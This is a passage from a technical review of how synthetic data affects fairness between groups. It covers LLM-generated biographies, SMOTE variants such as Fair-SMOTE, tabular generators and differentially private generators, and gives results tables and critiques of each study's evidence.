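The neutral prompt, which named only a profession, produced the widest disparities in hiring. Given this prompt, Llama wrote about women more often than men in five of the six professions, including software engineering. Yet training on these biographies did not lead the model to favour women in its salary recommendations. The proportion of women and men in a synthetic dataset may therefore be of little use in predicting how a model trained on it will treat each group.

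For the culture tests, the researchers asked the model to answer survey questions as someone from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture, or to say which of two people would agree more with a statement. They then trained it on a mixture of its answers and real survey responses. Adding 10% or 20% synthetic data generally improved detection of spam, hate speech and offensive or vulgar language. Detection of social bias, misogyny, homophobia and insults got worse, even with small amounts of synthetic data. Most of these changes were a few F1 points or less.

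Li and colleagues also found that the model's survey answers matched those of real people less well for Arabic and Chinese cultures than for Portuguese and Spanish ones. When synthetic data made up at least 20% of the training mixture, negative adjectives in the trained model's stories became less common for Spanish characters and more common for Arabic ones.

The researchers tuned the model for five rounds on half real and half synthetic biographies, using the neutral prompt. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women by a few thousand dollars, and the model chose Arabic candidates less and less often. Accuracy at identifying professions eventually fell for both sexes. A general loss of quality from repeated training on generated data is called model collapse.

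The direction of the bias depends on the model. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern as Llama, with larger salary increases for men and fewer women chosen in hiring. The salary gap generally widened with model size. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model shifted in women's favour on both tests, as did GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers trained on 89,600 biographies, half of them synthetic. GPT-4o-mini had already chosen women in about three quarters of hiring decisions, and training raised that share. Training also narrowed its salary gap, which had favoured men.

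Li and colleagues tested three remedies that leave the generator unchanged:

- The first puts a sentence before each synthetic text warning that it may contain bias. It worked best for identifying professions, and less well for hiring or for cultural questions.
- The second replaces names, genders and cultures with a placeholder or neutral words. It helped most when synthetic data made up 5% of the mixture and the bias was explicit. It often failed otherwise, because the same bias can appear in the rest of the text.
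- The third adds a penalty during training when the model's internal representations of real and synthetic text differ on average. It worked best for salary and hiring recommendations, particularly when there was little synthetic data.

No remedy worked for every task and type of bias. The third remedy can also miss a poor match within one group, because it compares only overall averages.

### Bias from ordinary prompts

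In both studies, the researchers chose inputs likely to produce bias, so the results show how susceptible the models are but not how large the bias usually is. Measuring its usual size would require prompts that a developer might use without intending any bias.

Recasens and colleagues included a condition in which all the examples were unaltered real records. On COMPAS, three of the models produced rows with a gap of 0.13 to 0.19 between African-American defendants and others, close to the gap in the real records. Qwen-70B's rows had a gap of 0.51. A classifier trained on those rows had a gap of 0.34 in its predictions for real people, compared with 0.13 for a classifier trained on real data. An unaltered prompt can therefore produce either a fairly faithful copy or a much more biased one, depending on the model.

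Real examples may also be skewed by chance. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 80 COMPAS records and measured the gap between groups in each. In the middle 95% of sets, the gap ranged from 0.35 in one direction to 0.11 in the other. When they altered 60% of the examples, the gap in the prompt was 0.36, barely outside that range. A developer with only 80 records could therefore unknowingly have a skew almost as large as the planted one, and the model would copy it into thousands of rows.

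In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, write synthetic biographies from prompts that did not specify anyone's gender. Each prompt gave the model either three randomly chosen human biographies from a profession or the opening words of one biography to continue. The researchers then trained the model on these synthetic biographies. Their main measure combines the equal opportunity gaps between men and women in 28 professions into one score, where zero means no gap. After one round of training, the score rose from 13.2 to between 15.8 and 17.5, depending on the method.

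This supports the finding that bias can increase without a prompt designed to produce it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Training on human biographies had already raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2, a similar increase. Later, the score sometimes moved by more than four points from one round to the next, so part of the first rise could be noise.

Other studies examine the generated text without training a model on it. In June 2024, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations (*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, 2025). When the prompt supplied a name, female applicants were on average 1.6 years younger than male applicants and had 0.9 years less experience. When the prompt left the applicant's gender to the model, the women were 1.3 years younger. US census data show no systematic age difference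 between working women and men.

Age differences of a year or two are small on one résumé, but they affect other columns of a dataset. The same model gave older applicants higher quality scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. If a developer used these scores as labels for a hiring model, the training data would contain both an invented age difference and labels that favor older applicants.

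The 2025 audit *Generating the Modal Worker* compared workers invented by language models in 41 occupations with US labour statistics. On average, the models over-represented women, Hispanic people and Asian people, and under-represented White and Black people. Women were most over-represented in professional jobs such as engineering and software development, while men were over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. Adding these invented workers to a dataset with too few women engineers could reduce that imbalance, but it could also make women an even smaller share of the dataset's electricians.

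## Comparisons of oversampling methods on records of people

SMOTE is more than two decades old, and most comparisons of oversampling on records of people still include it or a method derived from it. The method interpolates between a record x and a neighbour, which its inventors, Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, pick at random from the five nearest in the rare class. The new record is

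new = x + λ × (neighbour − x)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose an approved applicant earns £24,000 and has four years of credit history, and the neighbour earns £32,000 and has eight years. If λ is 0.25, the synthetic applicant earns £26,000 and has five years of credit history.

Interpolation doesn't work for categories, since there is no value between "tenant" and "homeowner". SMOTE-NC, the version of SMOTE for mixed data, interpolates the numbers and gives each categorical column the most common value among the nearest neighbours. To find those neighbours, it adds the same penalty to the distance for every category that differs, whether ethnicity or housing. The penalty is the median of the numeric columns' standard deviations within the rare class. In an example in *SMOTE-ENC* (2021), the standard deviations are 70.71, 31.82 and 21.92, so any mismatch counts as much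 as a difference of 31.82 in a numeric column.

The rule for categories can give a synthetic record a different group from the person it was made from. If an approved applicant from group B has three neighbours from group A and two from group B, the synthetic applicant gets the label A. The loan table has 400 approved applicants in group A and only 40 in group B. If the groups were thoroughly mixed, at least three of the five neighbours would come from group A more than 99% of the time. The penalty for mismatches makes such majorities less common, but how much less depends on the other columns.

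In the worst case, all 120 approvals that the lender adds to balance the outcome are labelled A. Group A's approval rate is then 56.5% (520 of 920), while group B's is still 20%. The statistical parity difference widens from −0.30 to about −0.37, compared with −0.32 when the additions keep the existing group mix. Group B's share of the table falls from 20% to 18%.

A developer can prevent this by running the method separately in each group-label cell, so that all the neighbours belong to the same group. But the synthetic records can then contain only categories that already occur in the cell. *Predicting Symptoms of Amotivation and Anhedonia among University Students* (2026) gives the example of a rare class whose patients received treatments 1 and 3 but never treatment 2, so SMOTE-NC could not generate a patient with treatment 2. A cell of 40 people is likely to lack many occupations and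 types of household.

### Balancing groups as well as classes

Ordinary SMOTE balances the classes without accounting for groups. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, measured the consequences on the Adult census records and proposed an alternative, Fair-SMOTE. The table shows their logistic regression results for women and men. The average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, and the last column shows how far the disparate impact ratio is from one.

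| Training data | Recall | Accuracy | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity gap | Statistical parity difference | Distance of ratio from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Majority class cut at random | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Minority class duplicated at random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| SMOTE | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
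| Fair-SMOTE | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Deleting or duplicating real records widened the equal opportunity gap and the statistical parity difference about as much as SMOTE did. Most of the widening therefore came from balancing the classes without regard to sex, not from the synthetic records.

Fair-SMOTE works as follows:

1. Divide the training data into the four group-label cells and find the largest.
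2. In each smaller cell, pick a record at random and find its two nearest neighbours in the same cell.
3. Build a new record column by column. Text values come at random from one of the three records. True-or-false values do too, 80% of the time, and otherwise copy the first record. Numbers move away from the first record's value 80% of the time.
4. Repeat until every cell is as large as the largest.
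5. Train a logistic regression on the balanced data, switch each person's sensitive attribute, and delete the records for which the prediction changes.
6. Train the final model on what remains.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the fifth step as removing biased labels, but the test it uses is based on a model's predictions, not the labels. Between 3% and 19% of records in their datasets failed the test. Most records that fail belong to people near the decision boundary, whose labels may be correct. If loan officers wrongly refused someone in group B and the model would refuse that person as a member of either group, the record stays in the dataset.

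The researchers tested Fair-SMOTE on ten datasets covering income, credit, reoffending, health, marketing and school grades. They used three types of classifier, and some datasets had two sensitive attributes, which made 36 comparisons. Fair-SMOTE produced significantly less bias than SMOTE in 32 to 34 of them, depending on the measure. On the Adult dataset, using it to balance all eight combinations of sex, race and income also reduced the sex and race gaps together.

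With a random forest on Adult, SMOTE slightly reduced all four measures of bias between women and men, so the paper's claim that SMOTE consistently increases bias is too strong. Fair-SMOTE also lost more accuracy than the researchers acknowledge. Its accuracy of 0.73 on Adult is below the 0.76 that a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. On COMPAS, accuracy in the comparison by race fell from 0.64 to 0.55, about what a model would get by predicting that nobody reoffends. Accuracy is a crude measure when classes are unequal, but the classes in COMPAS are nearly balanced.

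Fair-SMOTE tied with two earlier methods for reducing bias, Fairway and Optimized Pre-processing, on each fairness measure in at least 30 of the 36 cases. Its recall and F1 were better in a minority of cases, except that its F1 was better than Fairway's in just over half. The experiments did not include reweighting. They also did not test Fair-SMOTE's balancing and deletions separately, so it is unclear which of the two reduced the bias.

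*Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) did include reweighting. Its method, Fair Oversampling, adds records only to the less common label, as many as each group needs for its two labels to be equally common. In the loan table, group A needs no extra approvals and group B needs 120, so the method would close the gap in the training data but leave group B much smaller than group A.

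The method first applies ordinary SMOTE within the group that needs fewer records. For the other group, it starts from that group's own records but looks for neighbours among everyone with the less common label. Dablain and colleagues say this reduces bias by blurring the difference between the groups. In the loan table, it would make many synthetic members of group B resemble group A, which lowers group fidelity. Their pseudocode, however, takes the neighbours from a single group in both steps. It also reverses the subtraction in SMOTE's rule, which would put new records outside the line segment between the two real ones.

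They compared women and men in three datasets and assumed that the recorded labels were correct. These are the results with logistic regression, averaged over five test sets:

| Data | Method | Balanced accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | True negative rate gap | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | None | 0.647 | 0.144 | 0.073 | 0.089 |
| | SMOTE | 0.716 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.066 |
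| | Reweighting | 0.610 | 0.097 | 0.039 | 0.068 |
| | Fair Oversampling | 0.714 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Adult | None | 0.677 | 0.319 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| | SMOTE | 0.760 | 0.270 | 0.378 | 0.324 |
| | Reweighting | 0.694 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| | Fair Oversampling | 0.735 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.665 | 0.155 | 0.270 | 0.213 |
| | SMOTE | 0.673 | 0.196 | 0.258 | 0.227 |
| | Reweighting | 0.667 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
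| | Fair Oversampling | 0.667 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Fair Oversampling reduced every gap on every dataset, but reweighting did about as well on Adult and COMPAS. With a support vector machine on Adult, reweighting left a smaller equal opportunity gap than Fair Oversampling, 0.010 compared with 0.060. A fourth method, Disparate Impact Remover, alters the features. It was less reliable and increased that gap from 0.31 to 0.61.

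Fair Oversampling had higher balanced accuracy than reweighting on Adult and German Credit. This isn't strong evidence that the synthetic records helped, because this form of reweighting removes the link between group and label but leaves the rarer label rare. A fairer test would compare Fair Oversampling with weights that also balance the labels. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) shows that repeating records until groups are equal in size gives the same expected training objective as weighting the groups equally. In Ma and colleagues' theory, much of the gain likewise comes from balance itself.

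### Trees, neural networks and copulas

*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) compares SMOTE-NC, which interpolates between existing records, with four more elaborate generators: a Gaussian copula, a GAN (CTGAN), a variational autoencoder (TVAE), and classification and regression trees (CART). TVAE learns to compress records into a few numbers and reconstruct them, so it can turn new random numbers into new records. CART fills in a new record one column at a time. For each column, a decision tree groups real records by their values in the columns already filled in, and the generator draws a real value from the group that matches the new record.

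They ran the generators separately for each group-label cell and tried four ways of deciding how many records to add:

- **Class** makes the two labels equally common within each group. In the loan table, it adds 120 approvals to group B.
- **Class and group** makes all four cells the same size, which takes 600 records.
- **Group** makes the groups equal in size without changing their label rates. It also adds 600 records, but the approval gap stays at −0.30.
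- **Class ratio** gives the smaller group the same label rate as the larger one. In the loan table this again means 120 approvals, because half of group A is already approved.

In the Adult dataset, about 30% of men have high incomes. One oversampling option raises the share of high earners to half for both sexes. Another raises only women's share, to match the men's, and needs far fewer synthetic records.

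The datasets were Adult, German Credit, a Dutch census and records of credit card customers. For each dataset, the researchers trained XGBoost, a strong classifier built from many decision trees, without using sex as an input, and tested it on real people's records. They concluded that CART was the best generator overall and that the class ratio strategy was best for fairness. Selected Adult results show how much these conclusions depend on the measure. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is higher when a model separates the classes better, even if one class is rare.

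| Generator and strategy | Accuracy | AUC | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 0.868 | 0.798 | 0.178 | 0.059 |
| CART, class | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.174 | 0.076 |
| CART, class and group | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.194 | 0.048 |
| CART, group | 0.856 | 0.763 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| CART, class ratio | 0.857 | 0.780 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| TVAE, class ratio | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.142 | 0.033 |
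| SMOTE-NC, class ratio | 0.854 | 0.768 | 0.124 | 0.062 |

The favoured combination, CART with class ratio, cut the statistical parity difference by a third but nearly doubled the equal opportunity gap. SMOTE-NC achieved almost the same parity difference and left the equal opportunity gap roughly unchanged. TVAE had the smallest equal opportunity gap. A developer could justify using any of the three through the choice of fairness measure.

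On the Dutch census, CART with the group strategy reduced the statistical parity difference from 0.189 to 0.090, but accuracy dropped from 0.819 to 0.702. SMOTE-NC could not run on this dataset because every column is categorical. On the credit card data, the original gaps were only about 0.02, which left little to correct.

CART performed better when Panagiotou and colleagues divided Adult by both sex and race. Fewer than 200 high earners in the data were women from racial groups other than White. With the class ratio strategy, CART reduced the statistical parity difference across the combined groups from 0.221 to 0.163, while AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.781. CART was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds to fit the model and generate 10,000 records, compared with 19 seconds for SMOTE-NC and 216 for CTGAN.

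### The evidence on SMOTE in 2026

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (November 2026), Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues reviewed SMOTE's record and concluded that its effect on fairness between demographic groups is unsettled. They searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for studies that compared a model trained on oversampled data with one trained without resampling. Only five of these studies measured a disparity between groups. Four found smaller disparities after oversampling, and one found mixed effects.

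Those results are more favourable than the ones for plain SMOTE on Adult and COMPAS, but five studies are too few to be conclusive. All five concern health care, and the search would have missed most research on lending or hiring. AI systems screened the records by title and abstract, with one screener per record. The search also included any kind of oversampling, so the count combines methods that balance groups with methods that balance only classes.

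There is stronger evidence that oversampling damages predicted probabilities. Nine of the 14 studies that measured calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, found it worse after oversampling. Four found no harm and one was mixed. Suppose 2% of borrowers default, and a lender adds synthetic defaulters until they make up half the training data. The odds of default in the data rise 49-fold, so a borrower with a true risk of 2% gets a predicted risk of 50%.

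The distortion can also differ between groups. If the lender adds 120 approvals to group B alone, the odds of approval in that group quadruple. A model that takes group as an input would give a typical member of group B a 50% chance of approval instead of 20%, without changing its predictions for group A. The lender may want this correction, but the model no longer estimates how often the original loan officers approved such people. If the lender uses a similarly adjusted repayment model to set interest rates, those rates will be wrong for one group.

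Synthetic records also may not belong to the class they are meant to represent. To test this, researchers hide some of the majority class, oversample the minority class, and count how many synthetic records lie closest to a hidden majority record. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2022 review and a follow-up on medical data that found that this happened often, but both came from the same research group. Only six of the 71 experimental studies in the 2022 review examined the resampled data directly.

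Adjusting the decision threshold may be a simpler way to get SMOTE's benefit. In the review's own tests on 110 datasets, SMOTE improved the balance between the two classes' accuracy in 83.5% of cases, but improved ranking, measured by AUC, in only 49.7%. With strong classifiers, adjusting the threshold improved the balance more than SMOTE did. SMOTE also made TabPFN-3.5, a recent model pretrained on synthetic tables, slightly worse at ranking.

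*Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) extends the threshold approach to fairness and reports that a separate threshold for each group outperforms both SMOTE and CTGAN. However, the lender must then know each applicant's group when making a decision, which the law may forbid. Oversampling with synthetic records requires that information only during training.

### Resampling before splitting the data

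Oversampling can look much better than it is if the researcher adds the synthetic records before setting aside a test set. A person in the test set may then have served as a starting point or neighbour for synthetic records in the training data, so the model has in effect trained on a slightly altered copy of that person's record. Intharah and colleagues describe a case in which more than 20 studies had reported near-perfect prediction of premature births, but the scores fell sharply when other researchers split the data before oversampling.

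Resampling before splitting the data into training and test sets is a common error. The reviewers drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem, and read 110 in full. Of these, 46 resampled before splitting, 41 reported resampling only the training data, and 23 did not report which they did. After adjusting for the number of papers published in each period, the reviewers estimated that 37% of applications make the error, with a 95% interval of 26% to 48%.

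Leakage can also make a model look fairer than it is, because it most affects the group that is oversampled most. Fully balancing the loan table raises the number of approved applicants in group B from 40 to 400 and adds no approved applicants to group A. If the lender then holds out a fifth of the data, the test set contains about eight real and 72 synthetic approved applicants from group B. Nearly all of them closely resemble records in the training data, so the model will easily classify them correctly. The equal opportunity gap may therefore seem to close even if real applicants from group B fare no better.

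Chakraborty, Dablain, Panagiotou and their colleagues avoided this error by resampling only the training data. Their results may still be too optimistic if they chose settings by looking at test results, as happened in 35 of the 71 studies in the review. Chakraborty and colleagues tried three settings for Fair-SMOTE and kept the best, but did not say which data they used to compare them.

### What a few reused datasets can show

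All three fairness comparisons use Adult and German Credit, and two also use COMPAS. These datasets are public, so anyone can repeat the experiments, and comparing methods on the same split with the same classifier shows which works better in that setting. The Adult results include a clear failure, which is enough to show that balancing classes cannot be relied on to reduce gaps between women and men.

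The gap before resampling varies even between studies of the same dataset. On Adult, the equal opportunity gap between women and men was 0.24 for Chakraborty and colleagues and 0.32 for Dablain and colleagues, both with logistic regression, and 0.059 for Panagiotou and colleagues with XGBoost. SMOTE widened the logistic regression gap in the first study and narrowed it in the second. The studies prepared the data differently, and the third hid sex from the classifier. Such choices can affect the results as much as the oversampling method does.

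German Credit is too small for most of the comparisons made with it. Panagiotou and colleagues tested on a third of its 1,000 records at a time, including about 67 women and 166 men with good credit. Even if a model correctly identified 85% of each group as having good credit in the long run, chance would produce an average absolute gap of about 0.04 in test sets of that size. Most of the equal opportunity gaps they report for this dataset lie between 0.04 and 0.06, so the ranking of methods on it means little.

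A count of wins can also overstate the evidence. Fair-SMOTE's 36 comparisons come from ten datasets, two of which are editions of the same US medical survey. Intharah and colleagues recommend counting such related datasets as one family. They also found that in 68 of the 69 studies that proposed a method for imbalanced data, the proposed method ranked best, so a new method's better results than SMOTE in its own paper are weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

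The labels limit what any of these experiments can show about fair decisions. The Adult dataset records people's incomes, not decisions about them, so a smaller gap in predicted income doesn't correspond to a fairer outcome for anyone in it. None of the 110 applications that the reviewers read in full reported results from a deployed system.

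## Tests of how accurately generators reproduce each group

Oversampling deliberately changes the mix of people in a dataset. Other generators are meant only to reproduce the source data, often so that an organisation can share synthetic records instead of real ones. They can still reproduce some groups less accurately than others because of what Andrey and colleagues call approximation error and estimation error.

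Approximation error arises when a model cannot represent a group's patterns, no matter how many records it is trained on. Suppose loan officers judge applicants in group A on income alone, but in group B they give income more weight if the applicant owns a home. A model that captures only the relationships between pairs of columns can reproduce group A's approvals but will reproduce group B's less accurately.

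Estimation error arises because the source data is only a sample. Suppose half of the creditworthy people in each group own their homes. The share of homeowners among 400 approved applicants from group A would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points through chance. The share among 40 from group B would be off by about 8 points, and the generator would copy that error. A more varied group also requires more records for the same accuracy.

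### A definition based on equal loss

Andrey and colleagues define fair copying as an equal loss of usefulness. Let S be the synthetic data, R the real data and Tₖ a set of real test records from group k. The user does something with the data, written f, such as training a classifier, and u scores the result. The generator passes if, for every pair of groups j and k,

|[u(f(S), Tₖ) − u(f(R), Tₖ)] − [u(f(S), Tⱼ) − u(f(R), Tⱼ)]| ≤ τ

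Each square bracket is one group's change in score when synthetic data replaces real data, and τ is the largest difference between the groups' changes that the user will accept. If accuracy falls from 90% to 88% in group A and from 80% to 75% in group B, the losses are 2 and 5 points, so the generator passes only if τ is at least 3 points. A generator would also pass if both groups lost 20 points, because the test measures only the difference between the losses.

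The user can also leave the data unchanged and let u be a distance between distributions, such as the total variation distance within each group. The test then directly compares how accurately the generator reproduces each group.

### Why privacy noise distorts small groups more

Many copying generators add noise to satisfy differential privacy. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record. A generator M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs O,

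Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. The parameter ε limits how much one person can change the odds of any result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. One record can multiply a probability by at most 1.1 when ε is 0.1, by 2.7 when it is 1, and by about 22,000 when it is 10.

The simplest way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise must have an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, that is 10 people, whatever the count. An error of 10 is 2.5% of the 400 approved applicants in group A and 25% of the 40 in group B. If the noise removes 10 approvals from each group and the group sizes stay the same, group A's approval rate falls from 50% to 48.75%, and group B's from 20% to 15%.

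Slides from 2023 on the US standards agency NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list this as a hazard and state that differential privacy can create or amplify systemic bias. The direction of the bias is harder to predict because it depends on how the generator uses the noisy numbers.

### Separating size from complexity

Real groups that differ in size usually differ in other ways too, so Andrey and colleagues built artificial data in which they could vary group size and complexity separately. They drew ten random distributions over six yes-or-no attributes, one of which was group membership, and made four versions of each. In the base version, the two groups were equal in size and similar in complexity. The other three versions cut one group to 10% of the records, gave it a more complex pattern in which one attribute depended on three others, or did both.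 Each dataset had 40,000 records.

The four graphical models tested differ in which links between columns they can keep. MST arranges the links in a tree. PrivBayes and GreedyBayes let each column depend on a few others, and AIM repeatedly measures the small set of columns expected to improve the model most.

With little or no privacy noise, every generator reproduced the small group less accurately than the large one. Even PrivBayes at ε = 100 consistently reproduced the large group better, although the two groups' distances never differed by more than 0.01. A group's complexity affected accuracy only for some generators. When the groups were equal in size, MST and a version of GreedyBayes that allows each column to depend on only two others nearly always reproduced the more complex group less accurately.

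AIM without noise handled the complex pattern when the groups were equal in size, but it reproduced a small group with a complex pattern less accurately than a small group with a simple one. The researchers suspect that AIM chose links that suited the majority and were too simple for the minority. Consistent with this explanation, the extra loss of accuracy largely disappeared when they trained a separate model for each group.

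Privacy noise further disadvantaged small groups with both AIM and PrivBayes. At ε = 1, AIM, but not PrivBayes, also reproduced the complex group less accurately when the groups were equal in size, probably because the noise led AIM to select the wrong links.

### White and Black people in US census records

For a realistic test, Andrey and colleagues used nearly 490,000 records of white and Black people in the five most populous US states. White people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one. The researchers trained the generators on 80% of the records and produced 500,000 synthetic ones.

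The table gives two measures for each group, both multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten random splits of the data. The distance is the average total variation distance across all pairs of columns. The loss is the fall in AUC on real people when an income-level classifier is trained on synthetic instead of real records. WM, WF, BM and BF stand for white men, white women, Black men and Black women.

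| Generator | Models | Distance WM | WF | BM | BF | Loss WM | WF | BM | BF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1 | One | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| | Separate | 2.57 | 2.82 | 8.12 | 8.51 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
| AIM, ε = 10 | One | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| | Separate | 1.41 | 1.40 | 4.44 | 4.59 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
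| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | One | 5.30 | 5.15 | 14.05 | 13.28 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 2.41 | 1.80 |
| | Separate | 3.64 | 3.95 | 6.83 | 7.22 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 2.50 | 1.76 |
| MST, ε = 10 | One | 7.57 | 6.96 | 16.05 | 16.34 | 7.89 | 10.37 | 8.05 | 9.97 |
| | Separate | 4.84 | 5.10 | 7.80 | 7.13 | 7.30 | 12.65 | 15.91 | 11.58 |

Every generator reproduced Black people's records less accurately than white people's. With a single AIM model at ε = 10, the distance was about 2 for white men and women and about 8 for Black men and women. Some of that difference would appear even with a perfect generator, because two small samples of the same population differ more than two large ones. But with separate AIM models at ε = 100 and similar numbers of records, the distances for Black men and women were below 3, so chance can explain less than half of the distance of about 8.

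Privacy noise is not the main cause either. A version of AIM without noise had distances of about 3 for white people and 11 to 12 for Black people, though it also chose its measurements somewhat differently.

Missing links are a more likely cause. If 70% of white people and 40% of Black people own their homes, but the model keeps no link between race and housing, it gives both groups the overall rate of about 67%. That is wrong by 3 points for white people and by 27 for Black people. The error is about ten times as large for Black people because there are about ten times as many white people in the data. In single columns, AIM's distance at ε = 10 was 0.43 for white men and 3.86 for Black men, about nine times as large. Separate models, which cannot omit the link to race, reduced the distance for Black men to 0.54.

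The classifier's loss in performance differed less between groups than the distances did. With AIM at ε = 10, the distance was about four times as large for Black people, but their loss was less than twice that of white men. With a single MST model, the losses differed more by sex than by race, and white women had the smallest distance but the largest loss. A distance averaged over all columns gives equal weight to columns unrelated to income, while a classifier depends on the few that predict it.

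### When separate models help

Training one generator per group need not weaken the privacy guarantee. Each person belongs to only one group, so every model can use almost the full ε. Andrey and colleagues set aside 1% of ε to estimate the group sizes. However, each model must separately estimate the patterns the groups share, from fewer records and with fresh noise.

In the census data, separate models usually improved fidelity, most of all for Black people. They helped AIM most at ε = 10 and 100, where the losses in AUC also fell for all four groups. At ε = 1, distances across pairs of columns still fell slightly, but for Black men the distance across sets of three columns rose from 16.72 to 17.86 and the loss in AUC from 2.04 to 2.55.

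With MST, separate models cut the distance for Black men from 16.05 to 7.80 but raised their loss in AUC from 8.05 to 15.91. The researchers suggest that the separate models missed some information useful for predicting income that the single model had captured. A developer who checked only the distances would have chosen the separate models, which led to worse income predictions for Black men.

Separate models did better in an earlier study. Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024), in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, tried them with the generators MST, AIM and GEM on census records, with ε between 0.01 and 5. They scored each generator by its relative errors summed over the groups. Separate models reduced this error for all three generators, and at ε of 1 or more they lowered accuracy at predicting employment by at most about 2%. The method assumed reliable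 public figures for the size of each group, which may not be available for one hospital's patients.

Their results for AIM depend on the measure. Separate models helped with the averages of single columns at the larger values of ε. With tables of three columns, separate models helped when ε was below 1 and could hurt when it was above 1, the reverse of what Andrey and colleagues found. There is therefore no reliable value of ε at which to switch designs, and a developer has to test both on the intended task.

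### Earlier verdicts on private generators

Earlier studies of private generators reached conflicting conclusions about bias. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2022) compared PrivBayes with two private GANs on census, hospital and shopping records and on images of digits. One experiment varied the share of the rarer sex from 1% to 50% while keeping the two outcomes equally common in both sexes.

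PrivBayes made the groups more equal in size, and the effect grew as ε fell. PATE-GAN did the opposite. At every ε except the smallest, it produced hardly any members of the rarer sex when they made up less than 10% of the census data or 25% of the hospital data. DP-WGAN roughly preserved each sex's share when ε was above 0.1, but gave mixed results elsewhere.

PrivBayes makes group sizes more equal partly because it replaces the negative counts created by noise with zero. With noise averaging 10 in either direction, a combination of attributes that nobody has ends up with 5 imaginary people on average. If each group in the loan table had 100 such combinations, both would gain about 500 people, and group B's share would rise from 20% to 35%. These extra people carry no information about group B, which helps explain why classifiers trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy on the smaller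 group whether the generator had enlarged it or shrunk it.

PATE-GAN splits the real records among many networks, which vote on whether an example looks real, and adds noise to the votes. Each network therefore trains on few members of a rare group. When Ganev and colleagues cut the handwritten eights to a tenth of their usual number, PATE-GAN generated none, even without noise. At ε of 0.1 or less, it also created a link between sex and outcome, although the researchers had removed any such link from the data.

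*Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) tested MST and three other private generators with ε from 1 to 8. The other three often shrank the smallest group-label cell, and classifiers trained on their output had wider gaps in true and false positive rates. On census income data, the average gap was nearly twice that of classifiers trained on real data. MST kept the cell's share almost unchanged and did not widen the gaps. Results varied more between repeated runs at the same ε than between different values of ε. Deleting real records to make all four cells equal in size before training the generator reduced the gaps with almost no loss in accuracy, but the generator was then copying a deliberately altered distribution.

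*Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2024) compared eight generators. The table shows results for seven of them on the Adult census records at ε = 5. The parity gap is how much more often a logistic regression trained on the synthetic data predicts a high income for real men than for real women.

| Training data | High earners, women | High earners, men | AUC | Parity gap |
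|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 10.9% | 30.3% | 0.892 | 0.189 |
| AIM | 11.0% | 30.3% | 0.886 | 0.193 |
| MWEM PGM | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.850 | 0.168 |
| MST | 12.3% | 29.7% | 0.836 | 0.083 |
| PrivBayes | 25.9% | 34.2% | 0.846 | 0.051 |
| DP-GAN | 6.1% | 30.7% | 0.667 | 0.346 |
| PATE-GAN | 12.5% | 14.4% | 0.210 | 0.000 |
| PATE-CTGAN | 5.6% | 5.8% | 0.343 | 0.000 |

AIM copied the rates for both sexes and passed on almost the same gap. PATE-GAN and PATE-CTGAN seem perfectly fair only because the models trained on their output predicted a high income for almost nobody. This failure is hard to see from accuracy alone. With PATE-GAN, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.2% for women and from 80.4% to 69.5% for men. The drop was smaller for women because 89% of the women in the data have low incomes, so predicting a low income for nearly all of them is usually correct.

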